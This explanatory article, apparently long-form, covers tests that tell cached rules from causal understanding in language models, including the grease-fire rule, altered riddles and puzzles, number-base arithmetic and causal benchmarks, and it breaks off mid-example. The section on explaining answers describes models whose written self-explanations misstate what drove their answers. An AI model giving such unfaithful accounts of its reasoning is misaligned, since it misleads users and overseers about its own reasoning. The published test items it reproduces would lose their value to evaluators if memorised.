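# Telling a repeated rule from an understood one in the answers of language models

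## What separates a repeated rule from an understood one

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. People ask these programs practical questions, such as what to do about a rash, a lease or a kitchen fire, and the answers are often right. A model may give a cached answer, which it produces because the question resembles ones in its training text, whether or not the reasons behind the answer hold in the case at hand. Or it may have causal understanding, a grasp of what makes a rule hold, which shows when its answers correctly identify when the rule would change and how. An ordinary question gets the same answer either way, so telling the two apart requires a question on which they would lead to different answers.

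### One rule about fire

One rule that fire services teach is never to put water on burning cooking oil. The Royal Society of Chemistry describes a classroom demonstration of the cause. Once cooking oil reaches about 370°C, it keeps burning without outside heat. Although the oil is far hotter than water's boiling point, a thin layer of vapour forms around each drop of water and briefly delays boiling. Water is denser than oil, so the drops sink. When they collide, the vapour layer breaks, the water boils violently below the surface, and the steam throws oil into the air, where it has much more surface to burn. In the demonstration, a test tube of water tipped onto 3 cm³ of oil sends up a fireball about a metre high. St. Louis Department of Public Safety's *Refresher Course* (2012) describes a larger version at a firefighters' school, where an eight-ounce cup of water in a deep fat fryer made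 a fireball 30 feet high.

Replacing the steel pan with a copper one, or sunflower oil with rapeseed oil, changes nothing in that chain of events. A question changed in this way is a surface variant, meaning its wording differs but the correct answer stays the same.

The answer changes if the fuel is ethanol, the alcohol in drinks and in some motor fuels. Like oil, ethanol is lighter than water, but it mixes with water. CAMEO Chemicals' *Ethanol*, a datasheet for emergency crews, lists it as soluble in all proportions and gives its boiling point as 173°F, about 78°C. The burning liquid therefore stays cooler than boiling water and cannot flash the water into steam. The water dilutes the fuel, and enough of it puts the fire out. The ethanol question is a cause-changing variant, a question that looks like the familiar one but differs in a fact that changes the correct answer.

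However, diluting ethanol enough to put out a fire takes a great deal of water. Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Responding to Ethanol Incidents* (2020), a training manual, warns that ethanol still burns at five parts water to one and calls dilution impractical in the field. A fire instructor quoted in Firehouse says it takes four or five parts to one, which is hard to reconcile with the manual, and adds that water can spread the ethanol and carry the fire down the road. An older safety card, International Chemical Safety Cards' *Ethanol (Anhydrous)* (2000), lists "water in large amounts" among the extinguishing agents. CAMEO Chemicals allows water spray on small fires but notes that it may be inefficient, and says crews should use alcohol-resistant foam.

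Because of these limits, a test question has to specify the amounts of ethanol and water. If it only asks whether a crew should hose down a burning ethanol tanker, the sensible answer is close to "no", and a model repeating the oil rule would give the same answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the cached oil rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower oil is burning in a steel pan. Will a jug of water put it out safely? | No | No |
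| Rapeseed oil is burning in a copper pan. Will a jug of water put it out safely? | No | No |
| A spoonful of ethanol is burning in a steel tub. Will ten litres of water, poured gently, put it out? | Yes | No |
| A tanker of ethanol is burning. Will one engine's tank of water put it out? | No: too little water, and it may spread the fire | No, for the wrong reason |

Only the third question separates the two kinds of model by their verdicts alone. The fourth could also separate them if the tester asked for the reason behind the verdict.

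### Understanding as something one can do

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorizes a stack of textbook facts but seems to understand very little. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes the abilities such a student would be missing. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, including in a similar but different case.

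A tester can check the first ability by giving the model an explanation of the fireball with one step missing or wrong and asking it to find the fault. Asking why water makes an oil fire worse tests the second ability, and asking about the ethanol tests the third.

People who can explain a rule can usually apply it to a new case too, so a teacher who hears a good explanation can reasonably expect the pupil to cope with the next case. A good explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence of this ability. Fire-safety pages explain the fireball repeatedly, in slightly different words, so a model can store the explanation just as it stores the rule. A correct definition is weak evidence for the same reason. Answers to similar but different cases are harder to store in advance, because there are so many such cases and because their resemblance to the familiar case suggests the wrong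 answer.

Many epistemologists have concluded that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to ride a bicycle. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that these abilities are the same ordinary cognitive abilities that come with knowing a fact. The dispute matters little for testing, because she agrees that the abilities are part of understanding why, and the tests probe the abilities.

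James Woodward (1997) gives the tester a more exact standard. He holds that an explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed had the conditions been different. It answers what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists the requirements. An explanation needs a true causal generalization, E = f(C), that maps values of a cause C onto values of an effect E, and a statement of the value C actually had. The generalization must also give the right E for other values of C.

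For the kitchen fire, E is what happens when the water goes in. C includes at least whether the fuel mixes with water, how hot it is, and how much water there is. The colour of the pan is not in C, because changing it would not change E. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, since he would not have become pregnant without them.

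Woodward's account calls for two kinds of variant. Surface variants change something outside C and should not change the answer, while cause-changing variants change something inside C and should change the answer when E changes. A test that changes one condition and checks whether the answer changes as it should is called a counterfactual probe. Testers need both kinds of variant because a model that always gives the same answer passes every surface variant, and a model that changes its answer whenever it sees something new passes many cause-changing ones.

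The ethanol question is not quite a clean probe by this standard because it changes two relevant facts at once: ethanol mixes with water and burns at a lower temperature. A model might also get it right through a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer for some inputs without the general method, such as "water works on alcohols". To catch that, one could ask about octanol, an alcohol that barely mixes with water and boils at about 195°C. A model using the heuristic would say that water works on octanol too, while one reasoning from the cause would say it doesn't.

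Woodward's notion of invariance explains why the oil rule still deserves some respect. A generalization is invariant over the range of changes under which it still holds. Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch, captures something causal even though it fails when the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, "Never put water on burning oil" holds across pans, kitchens and cooking oils but fails when the fuel changes enough. The explanation in terms of mixing and temperature holds more widely and answers more questions. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and a test result is always relative to the range of changes the tester tried. A cook who knows about the steam but has never heard of the vapour layer understands the rule well enough for most purposes.

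The forum post *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* gives the example of using ibuprofen successfully against pain without knowing how it works. Using it well in more and more situations would require learning which pains it does not help and which substances act like it, and past some level of detail the shortest way to say all this includes the chemistry. The argument is plausible, and it means that the difference between knowing many rules and understanding the cause may show only in cases far from those the rules cover.

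### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

In machine learning, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction differently, dividing the ways of reaching a correct answer into memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization is retrieving a token sequence the model has already met, nearly word for word. For example, a multiple-choice question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a label nobody could derive from the question. Comprehension is association that still works when the wording changes. In one question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the link between the words is enough to pick "populated areas" from the options. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which the findings so far determine the next step and when to stop. Finding the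 flaw in an argument about preschool programmes requires reasoning because the solver has to try out several readings.

They connect the scheme to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include test questions or close copies of them. Having the questions themselves in the data turns a reasoning test into a memory test. A milder form occurs when the data include thousands of problems of the same type. A model trained on three school-style maths problems may have to work out the fourth, whereas one trained on 10,000 can solve the next by something like muscle memory.

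A cached answer, as defined above, can come from memorization or from comprehension in this sense. "Comprehension" is an odd name for word association, which is almost the reverse of what Hills means by understanding. A more serious problem is that the number of steps is a poor guide to whether an answer tracks the cause. A chemist sees at once that water will dilute burning ethanol. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition that may count as comprehension, even though the answer rests on the right fact for the right reason. Someone can also carry out a long search by following rules whose point they don't grasp. Nwadike and colleagues would probably reply that they set out to define reasoning, not causal understanding, and that is fair. They reject the view that reasoning needs an internal model of the world because, they say, it confuses the information a system has with the computation it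 performs, but answering the ethanol question takes both.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, some of which differed by a single word. For example, if soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, but if the soup is on the table, it gets colder. Both people and models did well on the first version and often failed the second. People averaged 71% correct over the whole set, while two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. Some components inside the models responded to a scenario's abstract structure and others to its particular content. The content-specific components contributed most to the resemblance between the models' answers and people's. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching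 in both people and models. The evidence is direct for the models but only inferred for people, because the study did not manipulate their neurons. Still, it weakens the case for treating pattern matching as a defect found only in machines.

Language models can reason, at least to some extent. By late 2026, AI had proved long-open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These proofs were not in the models' training text, so the models could not have retrieved them.

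A system that can find a new proof may still answer a question about a kitchen fire by repeating a memorized rule, just as mathematicians recite safety slogans. How a model produced a particular answer remains an open question that has to be settled case by case.

### How much one answer proves

Some arithmetic shows why the familiar question settles so little. Suppose a model is one of two types, a caching model or an understanding model, and compare how likely each type is to give the answer observed:

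evidence ratio = P(answer | understanding) ÷ P(answer | caching)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If both types answer the familiar question about burning oil correctly 95% of the time, the ratio for a right answer is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the odds don't change, even after a hundred right answers to such questions.

Suppose the caching model answers the ethanol question correctly 10% of the time and the understanding model 85%. One right answer favours understanding by 0.85 ÷ 0.10, or 8.5 to 1. One wrong answer favours caching by 0.90 ÷ 0.15, or 6 to 1. An observer who began with even odds would be about 89% confident of understanding after a right answer, and about 86% confident of caching after a wrong one. An observer who began by giving understanding one chance in ten would be only 49% confident of it after a right answer.

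The figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions.

- *The variant is new to the model.* If the training data contain the ethanol question and the caching model is therefore right 80% of the time, a right answer favours understanding by only 1.06 to 1.
- *The caching model gives the familiar answer instead of guessing.* On a yes-or-no question a guesser is right half the time, and the ratio for a right answer falls to 1.7.
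- *Understanding seldom fails.* Studdiford and Lupyan's participants were 88% correct when an action had its usual consequence and 70% correct when a small change to the scenario removed it. If an understanding model is right only 70% of the time on the variant, a wrong answer favours caching by 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.
- *The answers are independent.* Two right answers would multiply to about 72 to 1, but not if the second question swaps ethanol for methanol, since one heuristic about alcohols gets both right.
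- *There are only two types.* Real models may hold the cause for some subjects and the bare rule for others, so the odds concern this model on this subject.

The third assumption is the one people most often forget when they post a model's silly mistake as proof that it understands nothing. A wrong answer can come from a slip in applying existing knowledge. When Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group of people on questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their errors and even defend them, so inattention does not explain most of the mistakes. Psychologists still disagree over whether such errors show missing competence or a failure to express it.

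### Explaining the rule and explaining the answer

A user who asks a model "why?" may want either of two explanations. The answer to "Why does water make an oil fire worse?" is an account of the rule, an explanation of why it holds in the world, and anyone can check it against the chemistry. The answer to "Why did you tell me not to use water?" is a self-explanation, an account of why the model gave its answer, and it can't be checked that way. A model might advise against water because the words "oil", "fire" and "water" so often appear beside "never", and then give as its reason that drops of water sink into the oil and turn to steam. Its self-explanation would then be false, even though its account of the rule was correct.

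A self-explanation is faithful if it names what drove the answer. Nwadike and colleagues make a parallel distinction for chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer. They call the steps valid if each is correct and the whole is coherent, and faithful if they reflect the information the model relied on. Steps can have either property without the other. A tester can check for faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If the tester edits "ethanol mixes with water" to "ethanol does not mix with water" and the model still concludes that the water will work, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Lanham and others (2023), in which answers often stayed the same when the written reasoning was cut short or had errors added. They take this as a reason to train for faithfulness,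 not to give up on written reasoning. They also point to later work arguing that such tests can understate faithfulness, because a hint the model never mentions may still affect the answer through the steps it writes.

Another check, counterfactual simulatability, measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered questions. Someone told that the advice against using water rests on water sinking and boiling should predict a different answer for the spoonful of ethanol. If the model warns against water there too, its explanation has misled the observer about the model, even if it explained fires correctly.

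The most direct evidence is inside the model. At each point in the model's computation, a list of numbers called an activation represents its internal state, and researchers can read and alter these numbers. Sometimes they can trace a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and compare it with the method described in the model's answers. But companies do not share the internals of many of the strongest systems, so outside testers have only questions and answers to work with.

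## Riddles with the trick removed

Children learning to add memorize the rule that when a column comes to ten or more, they carry one. The rule works because people write numbers in base ten, where each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base nine, each place is worth nine times the next, so the carry comes at nine. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so the answer is 63. A pupil who has memorized "carry at ten" without learning why it works will write 62 both times.

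In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave sums like this to GPT-4 and three other language models. Addition was one of 11 tasks they ran both in the usual form and with a basic assumption changed. In the altered chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares. In the altered programming task, the model had to use an invented version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The general method for each task stayed the same but the correct answers changed, so each altered task amounts to a large set of cause-changing variants.

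A wrong answer in base nine could mean that the model had overlooked or misunderstood the words "base nine". To check, Wu and colleagues added an easier question that depends on the same assumption. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 29 in base ten but 30 in base nine, which has no digit 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base nine. When told to think step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base ten and 38.6% of the time in base nine. Misunderstanding could explain only a small part of that gap.

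GPT-4 did better in base sixteen (74.0%) and base eight (60.2%), which programmers use, than in base eleven (56.5%) or base nine. Nine and eleven are closer to ten, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to ten. But GPT-4 could also pick up the procedure, as its accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4% after 16 worked examples.

Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". They did not attribute the results to recitation alone, because models that were better at an ordinary task were mostly better at its altered version too, and longer sums were harder for GPT-4 in every base. If the models had only recited, skill at the ordinary task should not have helped with the altered one. But going from two digits to four hurt GPT-4 much less in base ten, where accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4%, than in base sixteen, where it fell from 74.0% to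 9.1%. This suggests that GPT-4 had memorized some of the ordinary sums.

One weakness of this method is that base-nine addition may be harder than base-ten addition. Wu and colleagues suspected that people could do it given enough time, but they didn't test anyone. Puzzles that become easier when altered avoid this problem.

### The cowboy who leaves on Monday

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it kept its form but had a plain answer that required no trick.

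| Original riddle | Answer | Altered riddle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. How? | His horse's name is Sunday | A cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. How? | Monday is the day after Sunday |
| What lives if you feed it and dies if you give it water? | Fire | What lives if you feed it and thrives if you give it water? | A plant, or any living thing |
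| Six people each take one of six eggs, but one egg is still in the basket. How? | The last person took the basket with the egg in it | Five people each take one of six eggs, and one egg is still in the basket. How? | Nobody took the sixth egg |

The horse called Sunday is a good answer to the original riddle because the dates seem to contradict each other. In the altered version they don't, so there is nothing for the horse's name to explain. A solver who knows why the trick works should see that the altered version doesn't need it.

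Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, in separate conversations. In the instructions, the researchers called the items word problems, not riddles, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the answers, and a human coder who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its grades. The researchers also gave each of 100 adults three original and three altered riddles, in random order and with no time limit.

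The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the originals. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

The human scores show that the altered riddles are not hard. The scores are weaker evidence that people choose their approach to suit the question, since someone who never thinks of tricks would also do well on the altered riddles. But people gave inventive answers to 63.3% of the originals and only 11.6% of the altered versions, so they did switch approaches. Each person saw both kinds in one sitting, which may have helped them notice that some had no trick, while the models saw every item alone.

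### Completing a riddle from its opening words

The models may have done so well on the original riddles because they had stored them along with their answers. To check this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and told it to continue word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left mainly the stock closing question, which a model could guess. They scored each continuation by the longest sequence of words it had in common with the real one. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo, which begins "I speak without a mouth", almost perfectly, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete.

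| Model | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
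| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that could complete more riddles also solved more of the originals, but stronger models might be better at both. Comparing individual riddles gives stronger evidence. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A cached answer would explain this pattern because it should help with the original and interfere with the altered version, whereas general ability should help with both.

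The effect is modest, however. For a model that solves half of the altered riddles, multiplying the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.76 lowers the success rate to about 43%. That seven-point drop is much smaller than the average gap of 34 points between original and altered riddles. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle nearly word for word and still got about half of the altered ones wrong. A more general habit of looking for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle probably caused much of the gap.

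The completion test also misses some kinds of memory. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles that it did not reproduce word for word. Nwadike and colleagues would call that comprehension, and they warn against treating every correct recall as memorization. Even a model that completes a riddle may have worked out the answer rather than retrieved it, because completion shows only that it has stored the question. The evidence connecting stored text to the model's answers is the fall in the odds on the altered version.

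Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It tied for the most riddles completed and still solved 86% of the altered versions, so a model that has memorized a riddle does not have to give the stored answer. It is unclear why Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from the other models.

### Whether looking for a trick is a mistake

One view is that the models' answers reflect a sensible guess about what the asker wanted. Someone who hears a question that begins like a famous riddle can reasonably guess that the speaker wants the famous answer. A speaker who says "Monday" where the riddle says "Sunday" may have misremembered it. In the models' training text, a question of this form nearly always has a trick.

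Fascendini and colleagues reply that calling this pattern matching or rational inference makes no difference, because the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick.

That is convincing for some riddles. "Fire" cannot be the answer to a riddle about something that thrives on water, whatever the asker had in mind. For others, the trick answer is still possible. The cowboy's horse could be called Sunday even if the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer key accepts this.

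The answer key sometimes accepts only one answer when another is defensible. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the only accepted answer is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over. Another altered riddle asks when Christmas ends, and the answer in the key is December 25, though anyone who counts the twelve days of Christmas could defend a date in January.

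The choice of answer key can change scores considerably. The researchers first planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but later decided to accept other valid answers too, which raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The contrast between people and models held under both keys.

A replication of another well-known test shows how far ambiguity can distort a result. In 2024, Mirzadeh and others at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) generated 945 new problems of this kind and found a similar drop. It then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each added detail was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which a careful solver might well take into account.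 On the 117 that passed, the drop was at most two percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The filter may have removed difficult problems along with ambiguous ones, and a second model used as a checker often disagreed with GPT-5.5. Even so, much of the original effect may have come from models making reasonable use of the added details.

Ambiguity can't explain most of the failures on the altered riddles, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% of the riddles right from the same instructions, and people got 80.5%. Neither could have scored so well if the wording had left the intended answer unclear.

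### Easier puzzles and the same puzzles in disguise

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to 97 well-known logic and maths puzzles, making small edits that left each with an obvious answer.

One of the original puzzles is set on an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting takes one from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the counts of the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of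 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

OpenAI's o1 model answered the altered puzzle correctly, but its reasoning was faulty. Its response reused the argument about multiples of three, which no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded from this that a single colour was possible. That doesn't follow, because something else could still rule it out. The response never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons. A test that scored only the final answer would have missed the faulty reasoning.

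Human graders found that every model did worse on the easy versions. They also counted how often a model gave a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly. GPT-4o did this on 31 of the 97 altered puzzles and o1 on 22.

A model might fail an easy puzzle because it can't do the reasoning, or because the puzzle resembles a harder one. To tell which, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles as surface variants, which kept the logic but changed the setting so that they no longer resembled the famous puzzles. The chameleons became football fans, and when fans of two teams met, both switched to a third team. Every model tested did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and OpenAI's o3 from 75% to 80%. GPT-4o could therefore do some of the reasoning it had failed to do when the wording was familiar. The gain for o3 was only about three puzzles.

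Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They report that leading models solved the originals almost perfectly. Four models appear in both studies:

| Model | Malek and colleagues: 97 originals | Malek and colleagues: 97 easy versions | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues: 149 altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 59.7% |
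| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 29.5% |

Some of the failures in *PHANTOM RECALL* are plain errors. In a classic puzzle, a condemned man should choose the room with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In a version that changed three years to three days, a model still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

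Others are harder to judge. In one altered puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability that two of them collide. The answer key lists zero, since they all go the same way. Several models answered three quarters, which is right if each ant picks its direction at random. One model's answer stated this interpretation, which seems fair given the odd wording. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that people do much better on the altered puzzles but give no human score, so it is hard to tell how many puzzles have this problem.

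### Thinking before answering

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their models used an extended thinking mode, in which a model writes out visible reasoning before it answers. One might expect such reasoning to help, because the model could notice that the cowboy left on Monday.

The puzzle studies seem to support this, since o3 thinks before answering and GPT-4o doesn't. But they are different models, and o3 is newer. It is cleaner to compare the same model with thinking on and off. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ones. Thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 73.3% to 52.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 67.7% to 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way.

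The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. One puzzle asks how many rabbits there will be if the first pair is permanently infertile. The answer is two, but a thinking model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and computed the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. Jang and colleagues call this input distrust, because the model treats the changed condition as the user's typing or translation error. Qwen3-32B recognized the changed condition more often with thinking on (96% of the time) than with it off (84%), so its extra mistakes with thinking on came from overriding the condition rather than overlooking it.

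If models answer wrongly because they are making a reasonable guess about what the asker meant, telling them that the question contains no errors should restore their accuracy. Jang and colleagues tested this on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Three versions of the hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the original problems. Doubt about the asker's intentions probably caused some of the lost accuracy, but not most of it.

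Cutting the thinking short helped more, raising accuracy on the altered problems to 51.5%. But it lowered accuracy on the originals to 28.7%, because those problems need long reasoning. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can't tell which setting to choose.

Results for newer models are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on trick questions with thinking on and off. On questions about what someone means in a social situation, thinking raised the two models' scores by 26.7 and 33.3 points. On questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase, it raised one model's score by 13.3 points and lowered the other's by 20. Both models now have stronger successors, so these figures may not describe the best models at the end of 2026.

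The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. A question that spread widely in early 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The usual advice for such a short trip is to walk, but the car has to be there to be washed. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answers. When the instructions made the model set out the situation and the task before deciding, it was right 85% of the time. Giving it details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%. The test covered only one question and one model, but it suggests the model had the knowledge it needed and wasn't using it.

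*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" when asked how to get to a car wash and made to answer at once. Six preferred walking in every phrasing of the question. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference, since the car must be at the car wash, yet every model's preference shifted with it. Compared with a trip to a coffee shop, the car wash pushed the models toward driving by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car therefore had some effect on their answers, but a short distance outweighed it. Varying the distance is more informative than recording a single wrong answer because it shows which fact the advice depended on.

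### How a published test wears out

An altered riddle works as a test only while its answer is new to the model. Fascendini and colleagues published all 30 pairs with their answer keys, and Malek and colleagues put their puzzles online. If a future model is trained on these pages, it may learn that the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday has no trick. It could then pass by retrieving the new answer, as earlier models retrieved the old one. The same applies to other published sets, such as the simple problems with subtly changed conditions in *Recitation over Reasoning*, by Yan, Xu and colleagues.

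Wu and colleagues' results show how much familiarity can help. GPT-4 did better in the more common number bases, and among the altered guitar tunings it did best with the one guitarists use most. Wu and colleagues point out that some of their other altered tasks probably appear online too, so the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions may be larger than the one they measured.

This makes progress hard to interpret. Malek and colleagues found that newer models did better on the easy puzzles. Those models may have been better at noticing what a question requires, or they may have seen more examples of altered puzzles. If a model released in 2027 scores 95% on the same 97 puzzles, the score alone won't be enough to tell which explanation is right.

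Keeping the questions private helps, but then other researchers can't check them for ambiguous wording. Another option is to generate new questions for each test. Malek and colleagues did this for tasks such as counting words and evaluating logical formulas, partly because fixed test sets lose their value as models improve. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja et al., 2026) changes the spelling in linguistics puzzles but keeps the logic the same. With the changed spelling, the best reasoning models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. Researchers have also replaced the familiar words in causal questions with nonsense and removed the expected answer from medical exam questions.

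As a variant of the car-wash question, a tester could ask whether to walk or drive when returning a hire car to a depot 100 metres away. The reason for driving is the same, but a model that has memorized only the car-wash answer may still answer "walk". The tester should also ask about collecting a hire car from that depot, where walking is fine. Otherwise a model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car and a short distance would pass.

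The completion test is less useful for checking whether a model has already seen an altered riddle. The altered version usually begins with the same words as the original, so a model that has memorized both may continue with the more famous one. If a tester enters the opening about the cowboy and the model completes it with "Sunday", the model may still have memorized "Monday" as well.

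## Causal questions with the familiar words taken away

If a model might recognize a question, a tester can remove the familiar words. This suits questions about causes, because the answer often follows from figures or a story in the question, while words such as "smoking" and "cancer" suggest an answer on their own.

### Pearl's three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chang (2026) gives the example of a warehouse where packages often fall from red shelves because those shelves stand near a busy loading dock.

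- *Association: what goes with what?* A package on a red shelf falls with probability 0.7. The notation is P(fall | red).
- *Intervention: what happens if we act?* If the staff put up a red shelf far from the dock, the probability is 0.1. The notation is P(fall | do(red)), where "do" means that someone sets the colour instead of just observing it.
- *Counterfactual: what would have happened otherwise?* A package fell from a red shelf by the dock. Would it have fallen if the shelf had been blue? Probably yes, since the activity at the dock shook it loose and the paint had nothing to do with it.

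Records of shelf colours and falls are enough to answer the association question but not the intervention question. Chang argues that a model trained on text therefore can't reliably predict the effects of actions in causal structures that the text doesn't describe. But text describes many causes and experiments, so the argument doesn't show how often a model will encounter a structure missing from its training text.

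### Replacing "smoking" with X₁

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tested whether models answer causal questions from the information given or from familiar words. They took 1,500 yes-or-no questions from CLadder, a benchmark built on Pearl's three kinds of causal question, with 500 of each kind. Every CLadder question comes with a list of its variables, so a program could produce what is meant to be a surface variant by replacing "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂ and leaving the numbers and other words alone.

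Two other benchmarks have no such lists. CRASS contains 274 counterfactual questions with four options each, and e-CARE asks about everyday causes and effects. In both, the program replaced every noun in the question and the options.

Yu and Zhou tested 14 models. All except Qwen3-Max are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five had between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nine had between 70 billion and about a trillion. All had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The table gives average accuracy before and after the change. The smaller models' averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that chose the same option every time.

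| Questions | Guessing | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention | 50% | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 25% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 50% | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

CLadder scores fell most on topics where the answer could have appeared in the models' training data. The smaller models lost 21.3 percentage points on intervention questions about vaccines and 12.1 on those about smoking, but gained 8.8 on questions about water. Yu and Zhou infer that the original scores come mostly from memorized associations and that the models show little evidence of reasoning from causal structure.

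They also point out that accuracy on association questions hardly changed, which they take as a sign that placeholders don't make every question harder. That is weak evidence, because the smaller models got only 50.8% of the original association questions right. They were already guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

CLadder's own nonsense questions are more informative. They replace familiar words with made-up ones but remain grammatical, and the five smaller models scored near chance on them too. One answered "no" to every intervention question. For these models, at least, unfamiliar words alone removed most of the ability they had shown.

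### A question about freckles

One CLadder item concerns a drug trial. Among patients not assigned the drug, 18% take it and 30% have freckles. Among patients assigned the drug, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. Does taking the drug increase the chance of freckles?

Assignment raises the share of patients taking the drug by 41 points and changes the share with freckles by −1 point. If assignment can affect freckles only through the drug, and nothing else differs between the groups, the effect of taking the drug is

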